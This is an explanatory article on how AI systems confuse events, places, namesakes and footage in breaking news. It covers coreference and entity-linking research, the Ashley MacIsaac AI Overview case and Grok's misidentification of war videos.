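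To make such details more explicit, Min and colleagues had GPT-4 write a short explanation of each mention in two steps, first describing the event from its article and then filling in names, places and dates. They then trained RoBERTa on the article and the explanation together. Wrong links between events of the same type fell by about 30% on ECB+, by almost 40% on GVC and by about 90% on the football corpus. The overall CoNLL F1 rose less, from 85.2 to 86.7 on ECB+, from 84.7 to 87.4 on GVC and from 71.7 to 78.7 on the football corpus.

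This method can only bring out details that the article contains. Min and colleagues note that some writers leave out background they expect readers to know. P2, "Portland warehouse fire still burning", leaves out such background.

Another approach is to weaken the shortcut. Ding and colleagues did this by creating training examples with altered triggers and context. Yao and colleagues changed the calculation instead. Their program scores a pair three times, using the full text, the details without the triggers, and the triggers alone. It adds a weighted version of the second score to the first and subtracts a weighted version of the third, so a match between triggers counts for less.

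Yao and colleagues report a CoNLL F1 of 88.4 on ECB+, two points above the best earlier result they list. That score calls for caution because it seems to come from the "oracle" version of Ahmed and colleagues' system, which scored 87.4 without the new method. Min and colleagues excluded the oracle results from their own comparison because that version uses correct answers from the test data. In the other versions, the new method scored between 82.7 and 86.2. These scores were still an improvement. For example, the system by Held, Iter and Jurafsky rose from 84.6 to 86.2.

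The CoNLL score of 88.4 came with a B-cubed precision of 79.6 and a recall of 95.7. The original system by Held, Iter and Jurafsky had a lower CoNLL score, 85.7, but a higher precision, 87.7, so it grouped fewer unrelated mentions together. On GVC, Yao and colleagues' method scored 85.2, slightly below the best earlier result in their comparison.

Reducing the weight of triggers wouldn't be enough to separate P2 from P4, because their other details match too.

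### Prompted language models and trained systems

Developers of AI assistants rarely train a separate coreference program. They can instead ask a general language model which reports describe the same event. In the most detailed comparison of the two approaches, Min and colleagues gave GPT-4 the ECB+ articles one topic at a time, with a few worked examples, and asked it to group the mentions. GPT-4 scored a CoNLL F1 of 76.8, against 86.7 for their trained system. GPT-4's B-cubed F1 of 77.2 was slightly below the 77.8 for matching words.

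GPT-4 made more wrong links between events of the same type than the trained system did (2,272 against 1,227), and it missed about three times as many correct links. Min and colleagues concluded that it relied mostly on the literal meaning of the mentions. When they supplied whole articles instead of only the sentences with mentions, the B-cubed F1 fell from 77.2 to 70.9. GPT-4 scored only 10.2 on GVC and 6.1 on the football corpus, but these scores are a poor measure of its ability because Min and colleagues had to cut off input that was too long.

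Asking about one pair of mentions at a time avoids the length problem. Yao and colleagues gave models two sentences and asked whether the marked mentions referred to the same event. On ECB+, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 79.2 and a Llama model 76.6, again well below trained systems. In a 2025 competition on a related task, traditional systems still led the four entries based on large language models (Novák, Konopík and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Fourth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution*). That competition was mainly about people and things within single documents, so it is only indirect evidence about events.

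Newer models are much better at judging whether two mentions refer to the same event. *From Single- to Cross-Document* (Wen, Han and colleagues, 2026) introduced MiGUE-Bench, a set of questions about Chinese news. It includes 300 questions of this kind about mentions in the same article and 300 about mentions in different articles. Each question has two options, so guessing would get about 50% right.

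| Model | Accuracy within one article | Accuracy across articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Pro | 97.4% | 96.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 97.0% | 93.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.0% | 91.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96.3% | 85.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 90.5% | 77.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 93.0% | 74.0% |

Every model in the table did worse across articles, and the gap was largest for Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model. This matters for search-connected assistants because they work from many sources at once. Wen and colleagues suggest that different articles add noise by describing the same event from different perspectives. Retrieving extra documents didn't reliably help. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy across articles fell from 91.0% to 89.0% with one retrieval system and 84.7% with another, while Qwen3-Max's improved by about two points.

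These percentages aren't comparable with the F1 scores on ECB+. Each question concerns a single pair, and language models drafted the labels. People then reviewed every question, but three of the models tested, Claude 4.5 Opus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max, had helped with the labelling. Wen and colleagues favoured pairs that models such as GPT-4o had initially got wrong, so the questions are not an easy sample. Accuracy also combines false merges with false splits, so it doesn't show which error a model tends to make.

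Even a small error rate on pairs can matter when a program builds groups from them, if one wrong link is enough to join two groups. Suppose a model wrongly links 3.6% of pairs from different events, which is GPT-5.2-Pro's overall error rate across articles, and suppose its errors are independent. If two fires have two posts each, there are four pairs with one post from each fire, and the chance of at least one wrong link is about 14%. With five posts each, there are 25 such pairs and the chance is about 60%. These figures are only illustrative, because real errors are not independent and many pairs are easier than those in the benchmark.

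Models were also less accurate on parts of events. When Wen and colleagues asked about subevents across articles, with three options instead of two, GPT-5.2-Pro was right 81.9% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 84.2%. In the attack on the market and the station, for example, a model might match two reports of the station shooting but fail to identify how that shooting relates to "the attack".

Some recent systems divide the decision into smaller steps. *TimelineAgent* (Min, Bao and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to build timelines from several articles. It first works out each event's date, using the article's publication date as a reference point, then checks whether two events are of the same type, and finally whether their participants and dates agree. The complete system produced better timelines than the prompted and trained language models it was compared with.

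In the Portland posts, dating P2's fire to Saturday and P4's to Sunday would be a reason to treat them as separate events. But P4 doesn't state when its fire began, so both posts could describe one fire that burned overnight.

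## How does a system decide whom or what a name refers to?

When the dates of the two warehouse fires are unclear, location could still distinguish them. P4 names a city, but several cities share that name. Entity linking chooses among them by matching the name to an entry in a reference database, often Wikipedia or Wikidata (a collection of structured facts that volunteers maintain).

### Linking "Portland" in four steps

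The program first finds the names. In P4, "Eleven now hurt in Portland warehouse fire", the only name is "Portland". A mistake here affects every later step. If the program took "Portland Warehouse" as the name of a company, it would search for companies and never check either city.

Next, the system lists the candidates, the database entries that the name could refer to. For "Portland", these include the cities in Oregon and Maine and the Isle of Portland in England.

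The program then scores each candidate. A simple method multiplies two numbers. The prior is the share of all uses of the name that refer to that entry, for example in links between Wikipedia articles. The context fit measures how well the surrounding text suits the entry. With invented figures for P4:

| Candidate | Prior | Context fit | Score (prior × context fit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portland, Oregon | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
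| Portland, Maine | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 |

Finally, the program chooses the candidate with the highest score, or none if every score is too low. Here it chooses the city in Oregon. The context favours the one in Maine by six to one, but the prior favours the one in Oregon by eight to one because it is more famous.

The context in this example includes P3, which reports eleven people injured in Maine. If the program read P4 alone, the wording would not favour either city, and its choice would depend only on the prior.

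Using a prior is not a mistake in itself. If the context fit is the probability of seeing this context when the name means that city, multiplying it by the prior follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Leaving aside the other Portlands, the scores then give Oregon a 57% probability and Maine 43%. If a program passes on only its top choice, its output omits how close the decision was, and an assistant may then write "Portland, Oregon" as if P4 had included the state.

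A prior can also be out of date. Suppose that by Sunday morning half the posts about a fire in "Portland" refer to Portland, Maine. With a prior of 0.5 for each city, Maine would score higher, 0.15 to 0.025. A prior based on Wikipedia links can't reflect an overnight change. One based on the last few hours of posts could, although a wave of mistaken posts would distort it.

Many newer linkers compare numerical representations of the text and the entry, or generate the entry's title word by word, instead of multiplying two separate numbers. They can still favour famous entries, because famous people and places appear more often in the linkers' training text.

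### Early tests of popularity bias

A test of entity linking can miss a system's bias toward famous people if most of its questions are about them. A program that always takes "Abe Lincoln" to mean the president will usually be right, even if it can't distinguish him from a musician of the same name. To test for both, Chen, Gudipati and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP*, built "AmbER sets", each containing questions about two or more Wikidata entries that share a name. Each question contains enough information to identify the right entry. For example, only one Abe Lincoln in the database has an instrument listed, so "What musical instrument does Abe Lincoln play?" must be about the musician. BLINK, one of the systems they tested, ranked the president's page first for this question and the musician's sixth.

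Chen and colleagues used about 79,000 questions and claims to test how well four systems find the right Wikipedia page. They measured fame by page views in October 2019. TF-IDF matches words and gives rare ones more weight, DPR compares numerical representations of meaning, and BLINK and Bootleg are entity linkers. The table shows the four systems' results on questions about people.

| System | Right page ranked first, most famous person | Right page ranked first, less famous people | Namesake ranked above the right page, most famous person | Namesake ranked above the right page, less famous people |
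|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 28.2% | 7.3% | 27.9% | 76.1% |
| DPR | 19.6% | 7.9% | 2.6% | 27.0% |
| BLINK | 40.5% | 24.6% | 4.4% | 27.6% |
| Bootleg | 77.1% | 59.1% | 3.7% | 28.7% |

All four systems did worse on the less famous people. The last two columns are better evidence of confusion between namesakes, because they count only the questions where a system ranked a namesake above the right page. A system can also fail by ranking an unrelated page first. DPR missed the right page for 92% of the questions about less famous people, but it ranked a namesake above the right page for only 27%. Bootleg, the best of the four, still ranked a namesake higher about eight times as often for less famous people as for more famous ones.

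TF-IDF, which matches words, also shows the bias toward famous people, even though it has no explicit measure of fame. This may be because famous people have longer articles and more pages about them, which gives it more words to match.

These systems are old, and the questions came from templates, so the percentages don't predict how often a current assistant would make the same mistake. Some questions also used rare nicknames, such as "The Big Cactus" for the basketball player Shaquille O'Neal. The test's design is still useful because a score that covers only famous people can hide the problem.

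### Same-name tests in 2026

*HELEA* (Jang, Kim and Ko, 2026) found a similar problem in two standard tests of entity alignment, a related task that matches entries in one database to entries in another. In one test, 82% of the correct pairs had identical names, and in the other 99.9% did. The wrong pairs rarely shared a name, so a program could do well by comparing names alone.

Jang and colleagues added 15,000 pairs of different things, almost all with the same name, to each of two standard tests. An example is *Romeo and Juliet* the play and *Romeo and Juliet* the ballet. On the original tests, a program that matched identical names had ranked the right entry first for 82.5% and 99.9% of entries. When it had to decide whether each pair in the new tests was a match, its accuracy was 41.1% and 45.7%. The size of the drop has no precise meaning because ranking and yes-or-no accuracy are different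 measures. The low scores are also largely due to the test design, because the program labels every pair with the same name a match.

Results for programs that also use context are more informative. The table shows the first two tests. Precision and recall apply to pairs here, so low precision means many of the program's matches were false merges.

| Method | Right entry ranked first, standard test | Precision, same-name test | Recall, same-name test |
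|---|---|---|---|
| Identical names | 82.5% | 44.8% | 82.0% |
| BERT-INT (2020) | 99.4% | 55.7% | 90.1% |
| ChatEA (2024) | 95.5% | 85.6% | 98.2% |
| HELEA (2026) | 99.3% | 97.3% | 96.1% |

BERT-INT and HELEA score almost the same on the standard test, but on the same-name test over 40% of BERT-INT's matches were false merges, compared with under 3% of HELEA's. HELEA uses a small model to find ten candidates, then gives them to a language model, Gemma 4 31B, along with the facts each database lists about them. This last step accounted for most of the difference on the second same-name test, raising F1 from 0.72 to 0.93.

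Current language models can therefore separate most namesakes when they have enough facts to compare. In the first pair of tests, HELEA had an average of 28.5 facts per entry from Wikidata. In the second pair, it had only 8.8 per entry from YAGO, and its precision was lower (92.5%). P4 provides only a city, a number and a type of event.

### Why short posts are harder

News articles contain many names that help to identify each other. If an article mentions Portland, Bangor and the governor of Maine, a linker can easily tell which Portland is meant. *Contextual Augmentation for Entity Linking using Large Language Models* (Vollmers, Zahera and colleagues, 2025) lists the sizes of several test collections. A standard collection of news articles has 4,485 names with database entries in 230 articles, or about 19 per article. A collection of tweets that Leon Derczynski and colleagues published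 in 2015 has 201 such names in 183 tweets, or about one per tweet, so the typical tweet has no second linkable name to help identify the first.

People also use first names, nicknames and abbreviations in posts because they expect their followers to understand them. Vollmers and colleagues illustrate the problem with the sentence "Angelina met her partner Brad and her father Jon in AK". Their system uses a language model to expand the names before linking them, so "Angelina" becomes "Angelina Jolie" and "AK" becomes "Alaska".

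Expansion works well for celebrities' names, but it could make the Portland error harder to detect. If a model expands "Portland" in P4 to "Portland, Oregon", it inserts a guess about the state into the text. Any later step that uses the expanded post will treat the state as something the author wrote.

### People and events with no entry

When the first posts about breaking news appear, the suspect, the victims and the event itself usually have no entry in any database. Researchers call them emerging entities. A system that links names to database entries should match them to no entry, but it may choose the entry for someone else with the same name.

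Suppose a post names the owner of the burned warehouse in Maine as Peter Lang, and the only Peter Lang in the database is a retired politician in Oregon. Both men are invented. The politician's prior is 1, because every recorded use of the name refers to him. His context fit is a poor 0.02, so he scores only 0.02, but a linker that must choose someone will still choose him because he is the only candidate.

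A minimum score can prevent this link, but no single minimum handles both names well. With a minimum of 0.025, the program would reject the politician and answer "none", but it would still accept the wrong link from P4 to Portland, Oregon, which scored 0.04. A minimum of 0.05 would reject all three links, including the one to the correct city, Portland, Maine, which scored 0.03.

BERT-INT had the same difficulty with real data. When Jang and colleagues used it to rank entries from the first same-name test, it put the right one first 93% of the time. Yet it did badly at deciding whether a pair matched, because it gave true matches and same-name mismatches nearly identical scores. The small differences were often enough to rank the right entry first, but no cut-off could separate the two groups. In breaking news the right entry is missing, so good ranking does not prevent a wrong match.

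Researchers often build and test linkers with little attention to people who have no database entry. Vollmers and colleagues found that their model sometimes produced titles that don't exist in Wikipedia, so they discarded any title missing from a list of real ones. As a result, the system can never name a person who isn't on the list, and their database dated from 2019. They report a standard score that counts only entities with an entry, so a linker gets no credit for recognizing that a name belongs to someone new.

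A system is especially likely to confuse namesakes who share other details, because those details also make the wrong person fit the context. Facebook users mistook a Sydney man for one of the alleged Bondi gunmen, who had the same name and lived in the same city. If a linker had an entry for the misidentified man but none for the alleged gunman, both the name and the city would have favoured the wrong link.

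### Linking events instead of names

Event linking applies the same steps to events. It connects a mention such as "the landing in Normandy" to a database entry or reports that none exists. Event coreference resolution compares mentions with each other and needs no database.

Descriptions of events are often vaguer than names, which makes it hard to list the right candidates. *Enhancing Event Candidate Acquisition for Event Linking* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "coming war" in a passage about the Australian politician Billy Hughes. The phrase refers to the Second World War, but the linker's top candidate was the Battle for Australia. The entry for the Second World War was missing from the list of 30 candidates, so the linker couldn't have chosen it, however well it scored the others.

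A system called MACE uses language models to collect an event's time, place, participants and type from the surrounding text. It removes unsupported details, runs several searches and revises them if the candidates are too broad. For the phrase "coming war", it dropped an unrelated date and kept "1935", Hughes's name and the title "Australia and the War Today". The Second World War then ranked first among the candidates.

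Making the candidate list longer was less effective than using MACE. When Zhang and colleagues increased the number of candidates for one linker, EveLink, from 30 to 100, its accuracy on Wikipedia text rose by 3.7 percentage points but was still about two points lower than with MACE and 30 candidates. For SEFEL, a newer linker, the longer list made almost no difference.

The option to answer "none" was important in their newspaper test, because 993 of the 1,762 mentions from the *New York Times* had no database entry. A program that always answered "none" would be right 56.4% of the time.

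| Event linker | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with MACE |
|---|---|---|
| GENRE | 23.5% | 42.8% |
| EveLink | 32.0% | 67.3% |
| SEFEL | 76.9% | 79.4% |

GENRE and EveLink did worse on their own than this trivial program would have, so they must have linked many events to entries for something else. SEFEL scores "none" as a candidate, which may partly explain why it did so much better. The newspaper collection covers 1987 to 2007, so even events that were years old often had no entry. A warehouse fire that started a few hours ago is even less likely to have one.

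If a linker correctly finds no entry for either Portland fire, P1 and P4 both get the answer "none" whether or not they describe the same fire, so the program still has to compare the posts with each other.

Speed is another obstacle to live use. Zhang and colleagues estimate that MACE adds about 9.6 seconds per newspaper mention and 12.2 per Wikipedia mention. At the lower figure, 20 posts with one event each would take more than three minutes if the system handled them one at a time. Zhang and colleagues suggest using MACE only for ambiguous mentions.

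### Namesakes in search agents

Assistants that search the web in many steps can make the same mistake even without a formal linking step. They read pages about several people or organisations and have to keep track of which facts belong to whom. *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,243 failed runs by eight openly available models, including GLM-5.2, Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. For each run, an annotator identified the earliest decisive error and assigned it one of six causes.

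Liang and colleagues use the term "misbinding" for attaching a relevant fact to the wrong person, organisation, role, time or relation. It was the cause in 141 runs, or 11.3%. They list confusing two entities with the same name as a typical case, but don't report how many of the 141 runs involved namesakes.

The 11.3% is a share of failures, and misbinding was the recorded cause in about 4% of all 3,288 runs that ended in a gradable answer. The true share could be higher, because Liang and colleagues set aside 431 runs that an automatic grader had marked wrong, some of which were genuine failures. The questions were difficult research puzzles, and about half the answers were wrong. Users' questions about the news may produce a different mix of errors. Only one person labelled each run, starting from suggestions by Claude Opus 4.6, so borderline cases are somewhat uncertain.

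More searching is unlikely to remove misbinding, because the necessary fact has already been found. In a quarter of the failed runs, the correct answer appeared word for word in the retrieved text. Models that searched more had fewer failures from missing evidence, but a larger share of their failures came from mishandling candidate answers or ignoring conditions in the question. The models also rarely detected their errors, and made an average of 16.7 more searches or page visits after the decisive one.

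A second model can sometimes find the error afterwards. SearchAuditor, the checking system that Liang and colleagues built, has a model examine the failed run in three ways and then weigh the three reports against the evidence. With GPT-5.5, it identified the right cause in 55% of runs. On a separate set of questions, Kimi-K2.6 corrected 17.4% of its failures with SearchAuditor's advice, compared with 9.4% when it started again without it. Those figures cover all six causes, and SearchAuditor was given the information that each run had failed, which an assistant answering a live question would not have.

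### A musician and another man's crimes

In December 2025, the Sipekne'katik First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled a concert by the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac because Google's AI Overview had falsely described him as a convicted sex offender. According to National Post's *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google for $1.5M over AI Overview sex-crime mixup* (2026), community members had complained after seeing the summaries, which contained false claims that he had committed crimes including sexual assault and internet luring and that he was on a sex offender registry for 20 years.

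MacIsaac told The Canadian Press (2025) that the information came from articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name. National Post's report supports this. By May 2026, a Google search about sexual offences by a Newfoundland man named MacIsaac returned a warning that the offences had been wrongly linked to the musician.

The two men shared a surname, but no report indicates that they shared a first name. News articles often use only the surname after introducing someone, so a passage from the middle of a court report might call the offender "MacIsaac". A system that read only that passage could easily take the name to mean the most famous MacIsaac. This would be the same kind of error as the Portland one, but Google has not publicly explained how the mistake happened. Its statement at the time referred in general terms to features that "misinterpret web content or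 miss some context".

The First Nation apologised publicly and acknowledged that it had relied on incorrect information. By then MacIsaac had lost a concert because of the summary, and he later told reporters that he had feared for his safety on stage. In an interview that infonews.ca published, he also said, "I could have been at a border and put in jail."

MacIsaac sued Google in Ontario in February 2026 for $1.5 million. According to CKOM, a Canadian radio station, he alleged in his claim that Google was liable for the "defective design" of the AI Overview and had never apologised. In December, however, he had told The Canadian Press that Google had apologised.

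The case could have tested whether a search company is responsible for a summary its own software writes. Canadian law gives considerable protection to people who only link to a defamatory page. Howard Winkler, a defamation lawyer who was not involved, told National Post that Google would struggle to use this defence because the AI Overview publishes its own summary. No court decided the point. MacIsaac ended the case with a notice filed on 29 July, according to *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (Powless, 2026).

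## Why are posts and footage from breaking events hard to tell apart?

Someone watching the Oregon warehouse burn on Saturday evening has no reason to write "Oregon" or "Saturday". P2, "Portland warehouse fire still burning", is clear to a neighbour who reads it within minutes. It becomes ambiguous when a search on Sunday returns it alongside P4, which also leaves out the state.

### Missing places

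Many posts about an emergency don't name a place, even when the people writing them are nearby. *Microblogging During Two Natural Hazards Events* (Vieweg, Hughes and colleagues, 2010) examined the Twitter posts of 46 local people during grassfires in Oklahoma and 49 during floods along the Red River, both in spring 2009. Only 40% of the posts about the fires and 18% of those about the floods gave an identifiable place, such as a town, street or highway. Some others gave a location that only a neighbour could use, such as flames "two miles away from my house".

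The flood posts probably named fewer places because local people already knew where the river was. They wrote "the river" for the Red River and used a name only for a smaller one, the Sheyenne. This works when every reader has the same river in mind, but people in Maine and Oregon can each assume that "Portland" means their own city.

The missing detail is often in the author's other posts. Vieweg and colleagues found that 78% of the people in the fire group and 86% in the flood group named a place at least once. But a keyword search returns only matching posts, so an assistant would have to look through the author's earlier posts separately.

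Phones can attach coordinates to a post, but few people turn this on. *Processing Social Media Messages in Mass Emergency* (Imran et al., 2014) cites a figure of 2% for posts about crises. Later counts are lower. *How do people describe locations during a natural disaster* (Hu and Wang, 2020) found coordinates on only 7,540 (about 0.1%) of 7,041,866 tweets about Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017. *Just Another Day on Twitter* (Pfeffer, Matter and colleagues, 2023) collected all 375 million tweets from 24 hours in September 2022 and found a location tag on 0.5%.

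Accurate coordinates can still mislead because they show where the user is, not where the event is. Some of the Harvey posts asked for help on behalf of other people. If someone in Oregon posted about a fire at a relative's workplace in Maine, the post's coordinates would point to Oregon.

Software can instead try to infer the place from a post's words. In *GeoCoV19* (2020), a collection of tweets about Covid-19, software found a location in the text of about 453 million tweets, while only 378,772 had coordinates from a device. This covers far more posts, but a program that finds "Portland" in P4 still has to determine which Portland it is.

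### Missing dates

A timestamp shows when someone published a post, which may be long after the event. Pfeffer and colleagues collected a day of tweets, of which 50.7% were reposts and only 20.8% were original posts that didn't reply to or quote anything. The posts with the highest repost counts were very old ones that people shared again that day.

Videos have even more dates. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, a clip of wrecked aircraft circulated as footage of damage from an Indian strike on Pakistan's Nur Khan airbase. Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, traced it to an Instagram post of 31 March 2025. The caption said the aircraft were at Khartoum airport in Sudan and had been destroyed in May 2023. The Sudanese army recaptured the airport only in March 2025, so someone may have filmed the aircraft nearly two years after they were destroyed. An assistant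 that relied on the latest post would date the destruction two years too late and place it in Pakistan instead of Sudan.

### When one event gets most of the posts

Similar events can get very different amounts of attention. On 12 November 2015, suicide bombers killed about 40 people in Beirut, and the next evening attackers killed 130 in Paris. The Islamic State claimed both attacks. For *Measuring, Understanding, and Classifying News Media Sympathy on Twitter after Crisis Events* (2018), El Ali, Stratmann and colleagues gathered 239,093 unique tweets with hashtags related to Beirut and 4,110,291 with hashtags related to Paris. These totals aren't directly comparable, because the collection periods differed and the Paris set combined two collections.

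A fairer comparison covers a little over three days from the start of coverage of each attack. In that time, Western news accounts in the sample posted 131 tweets about Beirut and 5,298 about Paris, a ratio of about one to 40. Arab news accounts also posted more about Paris (1,566 tweets, against 287 about Beirut). If a search returned 20 of the Western accounts' tweets at random, it would be more likely than not to return none about Beirut. An assistant could then answer a question about "the bombings" entirely from reports about Paris.

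Posts about the Beirut and Paris attacks also overlapped. In the Beirut collection, #paris was the second most common hashtag, with 66,898 uses against 95,280 for #beirut. El Ali and colleagues removed tweets that mentioned both attacks before comparing the coverage, which suited their study of media bias. An assistant can't remove them so easily, because someone comparing the two attacks may put both death tolls in one sentence.

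Older collections of tweets are an imperfect substitute for a live feed. Event2012, a widely used English collection of 120 million tweets, has more than 150,000 labelled tweets about 506 events, or about 300 per event, according to *Event Detection from Social Media Stream* (2023). *Représentations lexicales pour la détection non supervisée d'événements* (2020) reports that only 55% of the full collection could be downloaded in March 2019, because users had deleted many of the tweets. Testing a program on the remaining tweets therefore leaves out some of the posts that readers saw at the time.

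### Copies and early reports

Suppose 20 accounts repeat P4. A reader might take this as strong evidence that eleven people were hurt in "the Portland warehouse fire", although all 20 posts depend on one author and none gives the state. News articles have the same problem. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found that 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 were near-copies of an article from another outlet. In a labelled sample, most of the near-copies came from news agencies, papers with the same owner or syndication.

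The researchers then tested whether language models treat copies as independent confirmation. They showed four models 80 false claims about invented people, with either one report or three identical reports from different invented outlets. In another version, a note explained that the three reports were reprints of one wire story. The table shows how often each model accepted the false claims.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies with the note |
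|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

For the two smaller models, Llama and phi4, copies had a large effect and the note made no significant difference. The increases for the Gemini models were not statistically significant, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every claim or gave no verdict once it had the note. The number of outlets also mattered, as Llama accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from one outlet. With ten copies, acceptance fell to 44% for Llama and 50% for phi4.

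The models knew nothing about the people in these claims, as is often the case with victims and suspects in breaking news. But a live assistant would rarely be told which posts are copies, and copies are hard to detect once someone rewords them. A program that compared wording found 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 200 articles that a language model had rewritten. Instructing the model may not be enough either. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that telling models to consider the credibility of sources weakened the effect of repetition, but not enough to restore their original preferences between sources.

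Several outlets can also make the same early mistake. The Reuters Institute's *Truth is the casualty* describes how Indian television channels reported during the 2025 conflict that India had "invaded" the Pakistani port of Karachi. Some added that the army had entered Islamabad. All the reports were false, but a program that checked a claim by counting the channels reporting it would have found plenty of agreement.

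Early death tolls often change for legitimate reasons. After a strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, an early post reported 51 children killed. *Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?* (Chandra, 2026) reports that Iran later put the death toll at 153 or more. This was a real increase within one event, so an assistant can't avoid the Portland error by never connecting a low toll with a later, higher one.

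False material is also most common when demand for news is highest. X had its busiest days on record on 1 and 2 March 2026, just after that war began. RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking* reports that X pays users based on the views, likes and shares their posts get, which critics say encourages people to post fake war footage.

### What a model can tell from a picture

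A photograph of a fire rarely shows when or where it was taken. A vision model, which takes images as input, can use indirect evidence such as signs, number plates, vegetation and building styles. But two airport fires can both show smoke, tarmac and damaged aircraft, and two protests can both show a dense crowd with flags.

The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, tested how well chatbots use such clues. It showed seven chatbots ten news photographs and asked for the location, date and source of each, and whether it was real (*Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos*, Columbia Journalism Review, 2025). Only 14 of 280 answers (5%) gave the right location, date and photographer. GPT-5 did best, with just over a quarter of its answers correct. The chatbots were better at locations than dates, and worst at naming photographers.

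Most of the chatbots seemed to describe the picture in words and then search for those words. This loses much of the information in the image. One ChatGPT model mistook a photograph of a house in Morocco after the 2023 earthquake for one from Kharkiv, Ukraine, because both could be described as a kitchen with a partly collapsed ceiling.

A model can also give too much weight to one clue. In a photograph of the 2024 floods in Valencia, Spain, Grok identified a Spanish-style number plate and southern European buildings, but also a T-shirt that read "Venice Beach". It placed the floods in Venice, Italy. Perplexity, another AI search service, used the number plate, the buildings and the brown floodwater to identify Valencia. This was the only one of the ten photographs it got right.

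Models have done better at recognizing places in travel photographs. The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025) summarizes a test in which the investigative group Bellingcat gave 20 models 25 such photographs and compared them with Google Lens, Google's image search tool. A few ChatGPT models beat Lens by a small margin, and the rest did worse. GIJN, a network for investigative journalists, described a later round in which GPT-5 was less accurate than the earlier o4-mini-high. These tests covered only where a photograph was taken. Identifying a news event also requires the date, and the photograph often comes with a false caption.

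The way a user asks about a video can change which event an AI assistant links it to. *Grok Amplifies Misinformation*, a review by the Persian-language fact-checking organisation Factnameh, describes an AI-generated video of missiles falling. Grok said the video showed Iranian strikes on Israel when asked in English, but connected it to Gaza when asked in Arabic. Alex Mahadevan, who runs a media literacy project at the Poynter Institute, told Factnameh that Grok guesses what an image shows partly from the words in the question.

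Recent news can also affect how a model identifies a person. In May 2025, Grok identified a woman in a photograph as Jyoti Rani Malhotra, a YouTuber whom Indian police had arrested days earlier on accusations of spying. BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, found that the woman was someone else.

### What reverse image search and geolocation add

Reverse image search compares the picture itself instead of a description of it. It turns colours, shapes and textures into a digital fingerprint and looks for matches in a database. If it finds a copy from before the supposed event, the footage can't show that event. Alt News found the March upload of the Khartoum clip this way. The word "Sudan" was visible on an aircraft's tail 52 seconds into the video, but a system that examined only a few frames could miss it.

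Geolocation identifies where someone filmed a clip by matching its buildings or streets with maps and satellite images. Users shared a video of an explosion as a scene from the India-Pakistan conflict, but AFP matched it to a street in Beirut on Google Maps, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. A reverse image search on frames from the clip then led to longer footage of the 2020 port explosion.

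Geolocation can show where a video was filmed, and a reverse image search can show whether it was posted earlier, but one of them alone may not be enough. Another video shared as an attack on Nur Khan did show a fire near the airbase, so geolocation would have supported the claim. But Full Fact's *Clip of 2023 fire falsely shared as Indian missile attack* found that it had been online since at least 6 December 2023, when users said that tankers had collided. With new footage, a reverse image search may find no earlier copy, which is consistent with a genuine new video but doesn't show where it comes from.

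Matching images is also less useful if the matches have false captions. In a test published in August 2025, Full Fact's *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025), researchers searched for stills from misleading videos that the organisation had already investigated. Google's AI-written summaries failed to recognize fake footage or gave false information for at least ten clips. In four cases they repeated the false claim from social media:

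- A crowd on a beach, apparently in Goa, India, became people on a beach in Dover, England.
- A plane leaving Heathrow in May 2024 became the Air India aircraft that crashed in June 2025.
- A burning mosque in Indonesia moved to Barcelona.
- A crowd with Palestinian flags, filmed in December 2023, appeared at Pope Francis's funeral in April 2025.

Google said the problem lay in the search results, where the search had found the right video but on web pages and posts with false information about it, which the summary then used. Full Fact didn't report how many clips it searched, and the summaries changed from one search to the next, so the test shows how the error can happen but doesn't measure how often it does.

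### Wrong places in wartime

AFP's *Hey chatbot, is this true?* (2025) reports two similar errors from the India-Pakistan conflict. Grok identified the Khartoum video as a missile strike on Nur Khan, and it said footage of a burning building in Nepal was "likely" to show Pakistan's military response to Indian strikes. Users had already posted the Khartoum clip with the same false claim, so Grok may have repeated a caption instead of misreading the image. AFP gives individual cases and doesn't estimate an error rate.

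DFRLab had a much larger sample for the Israel-Iran war the following month. It collected about 450,000 Grok posts in English, Arabic and Spanish from 12 to 15 June 2025, and used GPT-4.1 to help identify the nearly 130,000 about the war. Almost half of these dealt with misinformation and verification.

The most detailed results concern one AI-generated video of a destroyed airport, supposedly in Tel Aviv, which had more than 6.8 million views. Grok replied to questions about it 312 times. Before X attached a community note saying that the video was fake, 31% of Grok's replies said that it showed damage at the Tel Aviv airport. The figure rises to 34% if it includes replies that treated the damage as real but placed it at another airport. Grok's replies named Beirut, Gaza and Tehran as locations, and reported the words "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport" in the video, where the only text was "Tel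 Aviv" in Arabic.

The video was fake, so any location Grok gave for it was wrong. Some replies also attributed the damage to a real missile attack on the Tel Aviv airport on 4 May, more than a month earlier. Grok judged another fake video, of collapsing buildings, to be real based on genuine news coverage by CNN and other outlets. The coverage established that attacks were taking place, but not that the video showed one.

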